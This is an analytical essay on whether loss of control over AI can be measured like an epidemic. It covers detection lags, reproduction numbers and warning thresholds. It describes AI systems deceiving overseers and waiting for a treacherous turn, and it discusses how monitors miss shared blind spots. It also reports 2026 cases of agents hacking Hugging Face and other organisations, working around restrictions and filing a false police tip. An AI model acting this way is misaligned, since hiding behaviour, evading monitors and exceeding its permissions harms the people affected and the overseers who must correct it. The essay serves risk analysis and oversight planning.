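Control over AI depends on both the AI systems and the people who oversee them, so people can lose it without any change in the systems. Suppose a company runs 4,000 agents and has 100 reviewers, each of whom can properly check the work of 50 agents. The reviewers can check every agent. If the company dismisses 40 of them, the remaining 60 can check only 3,000 agents, so 1,000 run unchecked even though the number of agents hasn't changed.

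*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this relation as a frontier. A fixed amount of oversight keeps AI aligned with people's intentions only below the frontier, and above it alignment decays unless institutions increase their capacity to steer.

This is a good argument against counting AI systems alone, but it doesn't rule out a ratio, such as the ratio of debt to income that economists use. For AI, the oversight is hard to measure. The same paper warns that AI auditors share blind spots with the systems they check. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same faults. A ratio that counted checkers would therefore overstate how much control people have when the checkers share blind spots.

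The routes to loss of control may also have no stock in common. A worm on television boxes, a model that sabotages its successors and a hospital that can no longer plan its shifts without AI are very different problems. Stix and colleagues found that the meaning of "loss of control" varies across other industries. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Nobody looks for a growth rate that covers both. The shared name isn't evidence that the AI routes have a common quantity either, although they are more closely related, because the same systems can be involved in several of them.

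### When a measure becomes a target

A number can also become less informative because people act on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose that a regulator allows AI companies an observed misbehaviour rate of at most 2%. One company's models misbehave in 5% of tasks and its monitors catch half of these cases, so it reports 2.5%. It could comply by reducing the true rate to 4%, or by letting the share that its monitors catch fall from 50% to 40%. The second requires no deliberate deception, only a lack of investment in better monitors. A company that improved its monitors would look worse, because it would report a higher rate with the same true rate.

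Retrospective audits offer some protection. EleutherAI proposes trusting the measure only while new tests keep finding misbehaviour that older tests missed and the results for old models level off. It concedes that a determined adversary might control what it reveals so that both conditions appear to hold. But EleutherAI thinks this balance would be hard to maintain and could require a large advantage over the auditors.

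Disease case counts have the same problem to some extent, since a government that wants fewer recorded infections can test fewer people. But an AI system, unlike a virus, might change its behaviour because it is being measured.

### A system that cooperates until it can win

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

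In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but such accidents become rarer as the machines get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. They release it, with disastrous results. Measured misbehaviour would have declined until the disaster, so its growth rate would have been negative.

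A treacherous turn doesn't require a hidden plan. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful and making money, until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception before then, because the AI had nothing to conceal.

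There is little direct evidence on how easily such behaviour arises. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce it in agents that learned by trial and error in simple environments. The researchers included a signal representing an observer and set the rewards to favour a treacherous turn. No agent learned one naturally, but the researchers could easily build one in by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable and were trained on a great deal of text about how people test AI.

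*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems can already deceive, understand their own situation and plan strategically. A system could use these abilities to wait for an opportunity, but having them does not mean that it is doing so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get around a faulty test were not waiting. Still, a system that was waiting would not appear in any count of incidents, so the counts can't rule one out.

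A sudden turn can still depend on conditions that develop gradually. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it carefully manages the pressure to use AI in critical settings, and they argue that malfunctions would remain possible even if researchers solved alignment.

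People could measure parts of this state by counting the AI systems that need no approval to move large sums, change other systems' code or operate infrastructure. Forest services similarly measure how dry the wood is without predicting what will ignite it.

If each such system independently had a 0.1% chance per year of a disastrous malfunction, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 5% with 50 systems and about 39% with 500. If the 500 were copies of one model with the same flaw, they might instead all fail together or not at all. The yearly chance of disaster would then be only 0.1%, but people would face 500 failures at once.

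A count of permissions would help people judge how much damage a turn could do, but not whether or when the turn would happen. The count also has no reproduction number, because it grows when people grant permissions.

### Several stocks with one threshold

A reproduction matrix can combine different stocks into one threshold, so the lack of a common stock is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose one stock is rogue AI systems on hijacked computers and the other is company agents that follow an unsafe plan. In each generation, every case produces on average 0.7 new cases of its own kind and 0.4 of the other kind. For example, rogue systems send the plan to company agents, some of which set up more rogue systems.

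Either stock would die out alone, since 0.7 is below 1. Together, each case produces 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 new cases, so the whole system has an R of 1.1. Starting from 100 rogue systems and no unsafe agents, the numbers develop like this:

| Generation | Rogue systems | Unsafe agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 65 | 56 | 121 |
| 3 | 68 | 65 | 133 |
| 8 | 107 | 107 | 214 |

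An investigator who counted only rogue systems would see their number fall for two generations and not exceed 100 again until the eighth, by which time the total would have more than doubled. The matrix also shows where to intervene. Cutting the cross-effect in just one direction from 0.4 to below 0.225 would bring R below 1, even if each stock kept reproducing itself at the same rate.

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to AI research. In one simulation, three research organisations are each below the threshold, but they share their advances freely and the network as a whole is above it. They get from human-like general ability to a much higher level in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, although they put in 25% more research effort and one of them is at the threshold on its own. Both results depend on illustrative parameters.

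Cross-effects matter for the threshold only if they form a loop. In an example from Brouwer, one type of case produces 0.8 new cases of its own type and 0.4 of another, or 1.2 in total. But the other type produces only 0.7 of its own and none of the first, so R is 0.8 and there is no outbreak. Similarly, self-copying systems may cause incidents, but leaving incident counts out of a matrix would not change R unless incidents lead, directly or indirectly, to more self-copying systems.

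R is valid even if the two stocks in a matrix have different units. If the investigator counted unsafe agents in hundreds, one cross-effect would become 100 times smaller and the other 100 times larger, and R would still be 1.1. But adding the stocks into a meaningful total would require a common unit. Each stock must also consist of cases that begin, produce others and end, as rogue systems and unsafe sessions do. Capability scores and shares of decisions aren't made up of such cases, so including them would require a different kind of model, such as Burtsev's, which follows the effects of small improvements.

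Measuring the cross-effects would be harder still. A table for all six candidates would have 36 entries, including 30 cross-effects that researchers have barely begun to measure. The estimates would also need to be precise. In the example with 0.7 on both sides, R exceeds 1 only if the cross-effects exceed 0.3. An estimated range of 0.2 to 0.5 would put R between 0.9 and 1.2, which doesn't settle whether the total is growing.

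EleutherAI recommends starting more modestly, by estimating a reproduction number for each known way uncooperative behaviour spreads, including misuse, tampering with training data, self-copying and transmission from one generation of models to the next. These estimates would not produce a single number for loss of control, but they could provide some of the entries.

### How well R works for diseases

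A disease's R varies between populations and is difficult to estimate, so it would be unfair to reject a reproduction number for AI because it varied between companies or was difficult to estimate. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, point out that the usual values for measles, 12 to 18, come from American data from 1912–1928 and British data from 1944–1979. A later review found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. Stopping the spread means preventing 73% of transmission at the low end of that range and 99.5% at the high end.

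R varies this much partly because it depends on how people live and whom they meet. It can also change as they react to an outbreak. *Demographic, jurisdictional, and spatial effects on social distancing in the United States* found that people's own decisions affected R during COVID-19 even where official restrictions were in force.

Epidemiologists also disagree about how to calculate the reproduction number. Li, Blakeley and Smith? (2011), in *The Failure of R0*, derived five different values from one model of malaria. All five equal 1 at the same point, so they agree on whether the disease can spread but on little else. They differ partly because people can count generations differently. If an infection alternates between people and mosquitoes with an R of 2 per step, its R from person to person is 4. Both values are useful, because preventing half of the transmission at each step would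 stop the growth, and so would preventing three quarters of it at either one.

Even the threshold of R = 1 can mislead, because Li and colleagues explain that in some models a disease that is already widespread persists at an R slightly below 1, although it could not invade a healthy population. The starting number of agents also matters in Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaborating agents. A smaller group could grow if its agents were more capable, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating the threshold for every new generation of AI models.

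The standard matrix calculation of R also assumes a starting point without any infection. *Transient dynamics of infection transmission in a simulated intensive care unit* notes that hospitals rarely meet this condition because patients who may be infectious keep arriving. An AI company is in a similar position if some of its agents keep forming unsafe plans on their own.

R is still useful for diseases because epidemiologists can estimate it again in each outbreak and it varies with things they can observe, such as crowding and immunity. If an AI system changed its behaviour strategically, researchers might have nothing comparable to observe. For example, a system might copy itself only when it can reach 10,000 unmonitored machines. Every test on a smaller network would correctly give an R of 0, but R might be 3 on the first network that was large enough. Repeating the small tests would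 make their estimate more precise but wouldn't help predict R on the larger network. A matrix would have the same weakness because, as Brouwer stresses, it describes a system only near its starting state.

One number could therefore work as a warning for forms of loss of control that spread from case to case and have already started on a small scale, but it could not provide reassurance about a system that has a reason to wait before acting.

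### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The numbers worth collecting depend on how a catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of risk that could lead to human extinction or permanent decline. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse.

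For a decisive risk, counting cases would help little, because there might be only one serious case. People would need to measure the conditions that make it possible, especially the resources that AI systems could seize and how capable those systems are relative to oversight. Burtsev's R_AI would help them judge how suddenly capability could outgrow oversight. The uncooperative share and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves also matter, but people would have to estimate them from tests before the event.

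An accumulative risk would leave more evidence. Relevant measures include incidents sorted by severity, unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents, and, most importantly, work that people have delegated and can't take back. Gradual disempowerment is also an accumulative risk, although it might need no final trigger.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment together undermine society. Some of these problems reinforce themselves. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. A matrix could in principle include such loops. But much of the harm in this scenario comes from people misusing AI that they still control, and even a perfect measure of loss of control would leave out that harm.

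Growth rates alone would not be enough either, because the outcome depends on how much resilience is left. Suppose a power grid has 20% spare capacity and loses two percentage points of it each year as operators come to rely on AI. A sudden 5% loss of supply would be harmless for the first seven years but cause a blackout from the eighth. The number of faults might stay the same throughout, so a useful measure would have to track spare capacity. Kasirzadeh discusses critical thresholds but does not specify where they lie.

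EleutherAI's model doesn't fit neatly into either category. No single event in the model decides whether people keep control, but the gradual change can still be fast. In a typical simulated failure, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months.

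## What a delay in detection implies with and without a growth rate

Writers who compare AI with the early weeks of COVID-19 borrow an argument that, fully spelled out, has four steps:

1. Harm is growing exponentially.
2. Signs of it arrive late.
3. By the time people see the signs, the true state is many times worse than it looks.
4. People therefore have to act while the signs still seem minor.

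The second step needs no growth rate, since anyone can measure a delay by comparing two dates. The third step needs one because "many times worse" refers to the backlog factor, 2^(L/D), which can't be calculated without a doubling time D. The fourth step follows from the third, but other reasons can also support it.

### The comparison with early 2020

Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, asks readers of *Something big is happening in AI* to remember February 2020, when few people were talking about a virus that changed everything about three weeks later. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in September 2025 that commentators had dismissed the pandemic long after the exponential trend made its scale obvious, and that talk of an AI slowdown repeated the mistake (PPC Land, *AI researcher challenges claims of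 development slowdown with exponential data*). *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that the length of task AI can handle doubles about twice a year, which would multiply it by a million in a decade. A modest level today is therefore no more reassuring than a few hundred COVID cases that are doubling rapidly.

The growth these essays describe is in AI capability, and Shumer is mainly concerned with how it will affect people's jobs. Other writers discuss the delay in detecting loss of control. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

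Combining a detection delay with a growth rate for AI capabilities can give a false count of out-of-control systems, even when both figures are reasonable. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, as in METR's recent measurements of time horizons, a six-month delay gives a backlog factor of about 3.2. That would mean the best models can now handle tasks about three times as long as they could six months ago, not that three times as many systems are out of control as have been detected.

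Several critics reject the comparison with COVID. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, calls it "fundamentally wrong" but agrees that capabilities are advancing fast. Coogan also disputes it in *AI Is Not Covid*. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply that reuses the title *Something big is happening in AI*, accept Shumer's account of what AI can do but call his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. So the disagreement is mostly about what follows from the growth in capability.

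Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that COVID spread whatever institutions did, whereas markets, regulation, liability rules and slow organisations stand between an AI system and its effects. This overstates the contrast, because people's decisions changed COVID's R considerably. The objection is strong for jobs and delegated decisions, which depend on managers and regulators, but weak for a worm that copies itself onto unprotected computers, because the worm doesn't need anyone's approval to spread.

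### Warning time

If a stock does grow exponentially, an analyst can calculate how much time a warning gives. Suppose people notice the stock when its size is x and lose control when it reaches y. At a constant growth rate r, the time between the two is

t = ln(y/x) / r.

Suppose people notice an uncooperative share when it reaches 1% and lose control when it reaches 10%. If the share doubles every four months, r is 0.173 per month, and the time t from 1% to 10% is 2.303 / 0.173, or 13.3 months. If the data are already three months old when people see the 1% figure, and an effective response takes six months, they have 4.3 months to decide what to do.

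The same formula gives the latest reading at which a response would still be in time, which is y × 2^(−(L + A)/D), where A is the response time. With the same lag and response time, the results for three doubling times are:

| Doubling time | Time from 1% to 10% | Time left to decide | Latest useful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.6 months | None (2.4 months too late) | 0.4% |
| 4 months | 13.3 months | 4.3 months | 2.1% |
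| 8 months | 26.6 months | 17.6 months | 4.6% |

Making tests sensitive enough to detect the stock at half the size gains only one doubling time, however small the stock is. If the stock doubles every month, gaining three months would require tests that detect it at an eighth of the size. Cutting the response time by three months would gain the same amount, whatever the growth rate.

Nobody can fill in the formula for loss of control. The uncooperative share has no measured r, and estimating its current size x requires knowing how much misbehaviour audits miss. The closest thing to a published y is EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary 10% line. If people actually lost control at 5%, the spare time in the example with a four-month doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to 0.3.

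### How long detection took in 2026

Several real delays in detection have known dates. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October (Lund, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The police called the delay "unacceptable", although the tip had ended up in spam and never reached the homicide investigators.

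Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during testing, the first in April, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the three organisations said they had not noticed anything. The attack on Hugging Face came to light faster. Its main phase began on 8 July, after preliminary activity that started in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company that day. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

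| Case | Start | Discovery by the AI company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Break-ins at three organisations | April | Between 23 and 30 July | 12 to 17 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face, main phase | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, with its preparation | May | 20 July | 7 to 11 weeks |

The last two rows describe one attack, so even a well-documented case has no single delay. These delays also don't measure how long signs take to appear. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, on 23 July. If OpenAI had waited another month, Anthropic might well have found the break-ins a month later. The next delay could be much shorter if companies now check their records routinely, or much longer if they stop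 checking.

The 72 days in Philadelphia differ from a lag in an epidemic because one false tip doesn't lead to another. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. More such mistakes would come from running more of these tasks, and changing the instructions or ending the exercise would stop them. If false tips had been doubling every 36 days, there would have been four times as many by late September as on 18 July.

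Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other kinds of unintended action, such as working around restrictions on paid data. The company judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. That judgement covers only identified cases, but the delay in detection alone doesn't justify multiplying their number to estimate a total.

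### What a delay hides when nothing multiplies

If events occur at a steady pace, the number unseen is the pace multiplied by the lag. Suppose an exercise like Anthropic's produced five improper submissions a week and the company found each one after 72 days. About 51 would be unseen at any moment. After half a year, the company would know of 79 out of 130, so the true total would be about 1.6 times the known one. After two years, it would be only 1.1 times as high. Under exponential growth, this ratio stays the same however long the process has been running. Doubling the lag doubles the number of unseen events at a steady pace, but under exponential growth it squares the ratio, so a ratio of 4 becomes 16.

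The pace may not be steady, because people keep giving agents more tasks. If the number of tasks doubles every six months and the error rate stays the same, errors also double every six months. The backlog formula then applies, because it holds whatever the cause of the growth. But this growth would end when people stopped adding tasks, whereas an outbreak can continue without anyone's help. The formula also requires a stable doubling time, which the Loss of Control Observatory's incident count lacks.

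A sudden catastrophe may have no stock behind it at all. Suppose that a disastrous event has a constant chance h per year, whatever has happened before. The probability that at least one has occurred unseen during a lag L is

1 − e^(−hL).

If the chance of an event is 2% a year and detection lags by six months, the chance that an event occurs during the lag is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. Cutting the lag to one month would lower this to about 0.2%. Faster detection would help people limit the damage, but it would not make the event less likely, and the chance of at least one event over ten years would still be 18%. If a catastrophe would happen this way, preventing the event matters more than detecting it sooner, unless a quick response could reverse it.

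A record without such an event is only weak evidence about h. Five years without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any h up to 0.6 per year, which means a 45% chance of an event each year. At that upper limit, the chance that one had already occurred during a six-month lag would be 26% instead of 1%. The 1% figure therefore depends on a judgement about h.

A new model can also change the rate of forbidden actions overnight. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and the current model takes a forbidden action in one task in 100,000, or ten times a day. Its successor does so in one task in 1,000. No curve fitted to the company's months of flat data would predict the 1,000 forbidden actions on the day of the switch. If detection takes ten days, the new model will have taken 10,000 forbidden actions before the first of them appears in the data.

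The company can limit this number without faster detection or a forecast by releasing the new model slowly. If it gives the model only 1% of the tasks for the first ten days, the model will take about 100 forbidden actions in that time. This works as long as the harm depends on how much the model is used. It would not protect the company against a model that needs only one opportunity to cause serious harm.

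### When the delay grows

All these calculations treat the lag as fixed. If AI systems became better at hiding what they do, the lag would grow, and the measured growth rate would be wrong as well. At time t, the newest visible events are those from t − L. If the true stock grows as e^(rt), the visible stock grows at the rate

r × (1 − dL/dt),

where dL/dt is how fast the lag lengthens. If the lag grows by half a month every month, a stock that doubles every four months appears to double every eight. If the lag grows by a full month every month, the visible stock doesn't grow at all.

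Past lags also mislead because people can calculate them only for incidents they have found. If 100 incidents happen in one month, and half come to light after one month and half after a year, an analyst who looks three months later sees 50 incidents and an average lag of one month. The true average is 6.5 months. Epidemiologists can correct for this when they know from earlier patients how long slow cases take to come to light. The same correction could fail for AI systems that hide their behaviour if the earlier cases came from models that were worse at hiding it.

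The known cases of 2026 provide little evidence of lags like this. The Philadelphia tip was recorded in a web form and in Anthropic's own records. In one of the break-ins, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company may have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find a few cases, but this search could succeed because the transcripts recorded what the models had done.

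These are also the cases most likely to be detected, so we can't infer from them how many better-hidden ones exist. If a system were waiting to make a treacherous turn, the lag would last until the turn, and averaging earlier lags wouldn't help predict when that would happen.

### Acting early without a growth rate

The case for preparing early can rest on two other facts that don't depend on r: some losses of control might be irreversible, and responses are slow. Willison notes that in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator control of several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours. A response that takes days to organise can't prevent that, even if the attack never spreads further. People have to decide beforehand who may shut the agents down and make sure that this person can do it.

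Irreversibility also weakens the usual reason for waiting, that people will know more later, because better information is of little use if nobody can act on it by then. In EleutherAI's model, for example, people who fall too far behind in overseeing AI lose the AI tools they would need to catch up. That is a reason to protect those tools early, whether the uncooperative share is doubling, rising steadily or about to jump.

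The argument still requires some idea of the risk. Suppose that preparation costs $1 billion and halves the chance of an irreversible loss of $500 billion. If that chance is 2%, the expected benefit is $5 billion. If it is 0.2%, the benefit is $0.5 billion and the preparation isn't worth its price. People only need to judge whether the chance is above the break-even point of 0.4%.

But this kind of argument doesn't support the third step of the borrowed one. A town can justify a fire brigade by how quickly fires destroy houses and how long it takes to train a crew, but those reasons don't show that several times as many houses are burning as people have reported. Likewise, someone can argue that AI companies should rehearse shutdowns because failures may be irreversible, but that doesn't show that the situation is already many times worse than it appears.

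An early sign can matter even without a growth rate. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) compares the launch of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. People on the beach should leave at once, without measuring how fast the water is retreating. That advice is sound because earlier tsunamis have shown what the sign means and because leaving a beach is easy. For AI, nobody has seen a comparable sign precede a disaster, and some of the proposed responses would be very expensive.

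### False alarms and the alarm that may never come

False alarms are especially common when the event is rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a warning sign appears in 90% of years when one is coming and in 10% of other years. Then about one warning in six is correct. People who took drastic action after every warning would usually be wrong, and after a few mistakes they might ignore the next warning.

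A rise in observed misbehaviour is also an imperfect warning in EleutherAI's simulations, where every path that ends well looks almost the same as one that ends badly. A government that halted AI development at every such rise could therefore do so unnecessarily. EleutherAI points out that people would then lose much of the value of AI, and that the power to halt all development would have to be concentrated in a regulator. Information about the risk can spread without concentrating power, so EleutherAI would like a warning system that lets many people respond in their own way.

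How good a warning has to be therefore depends on what people do about it. Most of Shumer's practical advice, such as using AI for an hour a day and building up savings, would do a reader little harm if the comparison with COVID proved wrong. Keeping complete records of what agents do, or releasing new models in stages, demands more of a company but is still easy to reverse, unlike shutting down an industry.

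Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts is risky because one may not come in time. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. When people sat there alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows there is a fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AI as capable as people before it was too late, and thought experts would keep disagreeing until then.

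Yudkowsky's argument is more about response time than detection lag, because everyone in his analogy can see the smoke. Events up to 2026 only partly support it. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records within two days, so one company's incident can alert another. But the disclosure did not produce agreement on how dangerous AI is. The argument also can't show that a catastrophe is near, because if no agreed alarm would sound whether AI is safe or dangerous, we can't infer either from its absence.

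People can shorten the response time by agreeing on triggers in advance. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends writing down predictions and comparing them with what happens, and suggests that this would have improved the debate about COVID. An AI company could similarly announce that it will suspend its agents' internet access if the rate of forbidden actions in a random sample of tasks exceeds a certain threshold. The first thresholds would be rough guesses, since nobody knows r or y. But the company could act as soon as the rate crossed one, without waiting for everyone to agree on what it meant.
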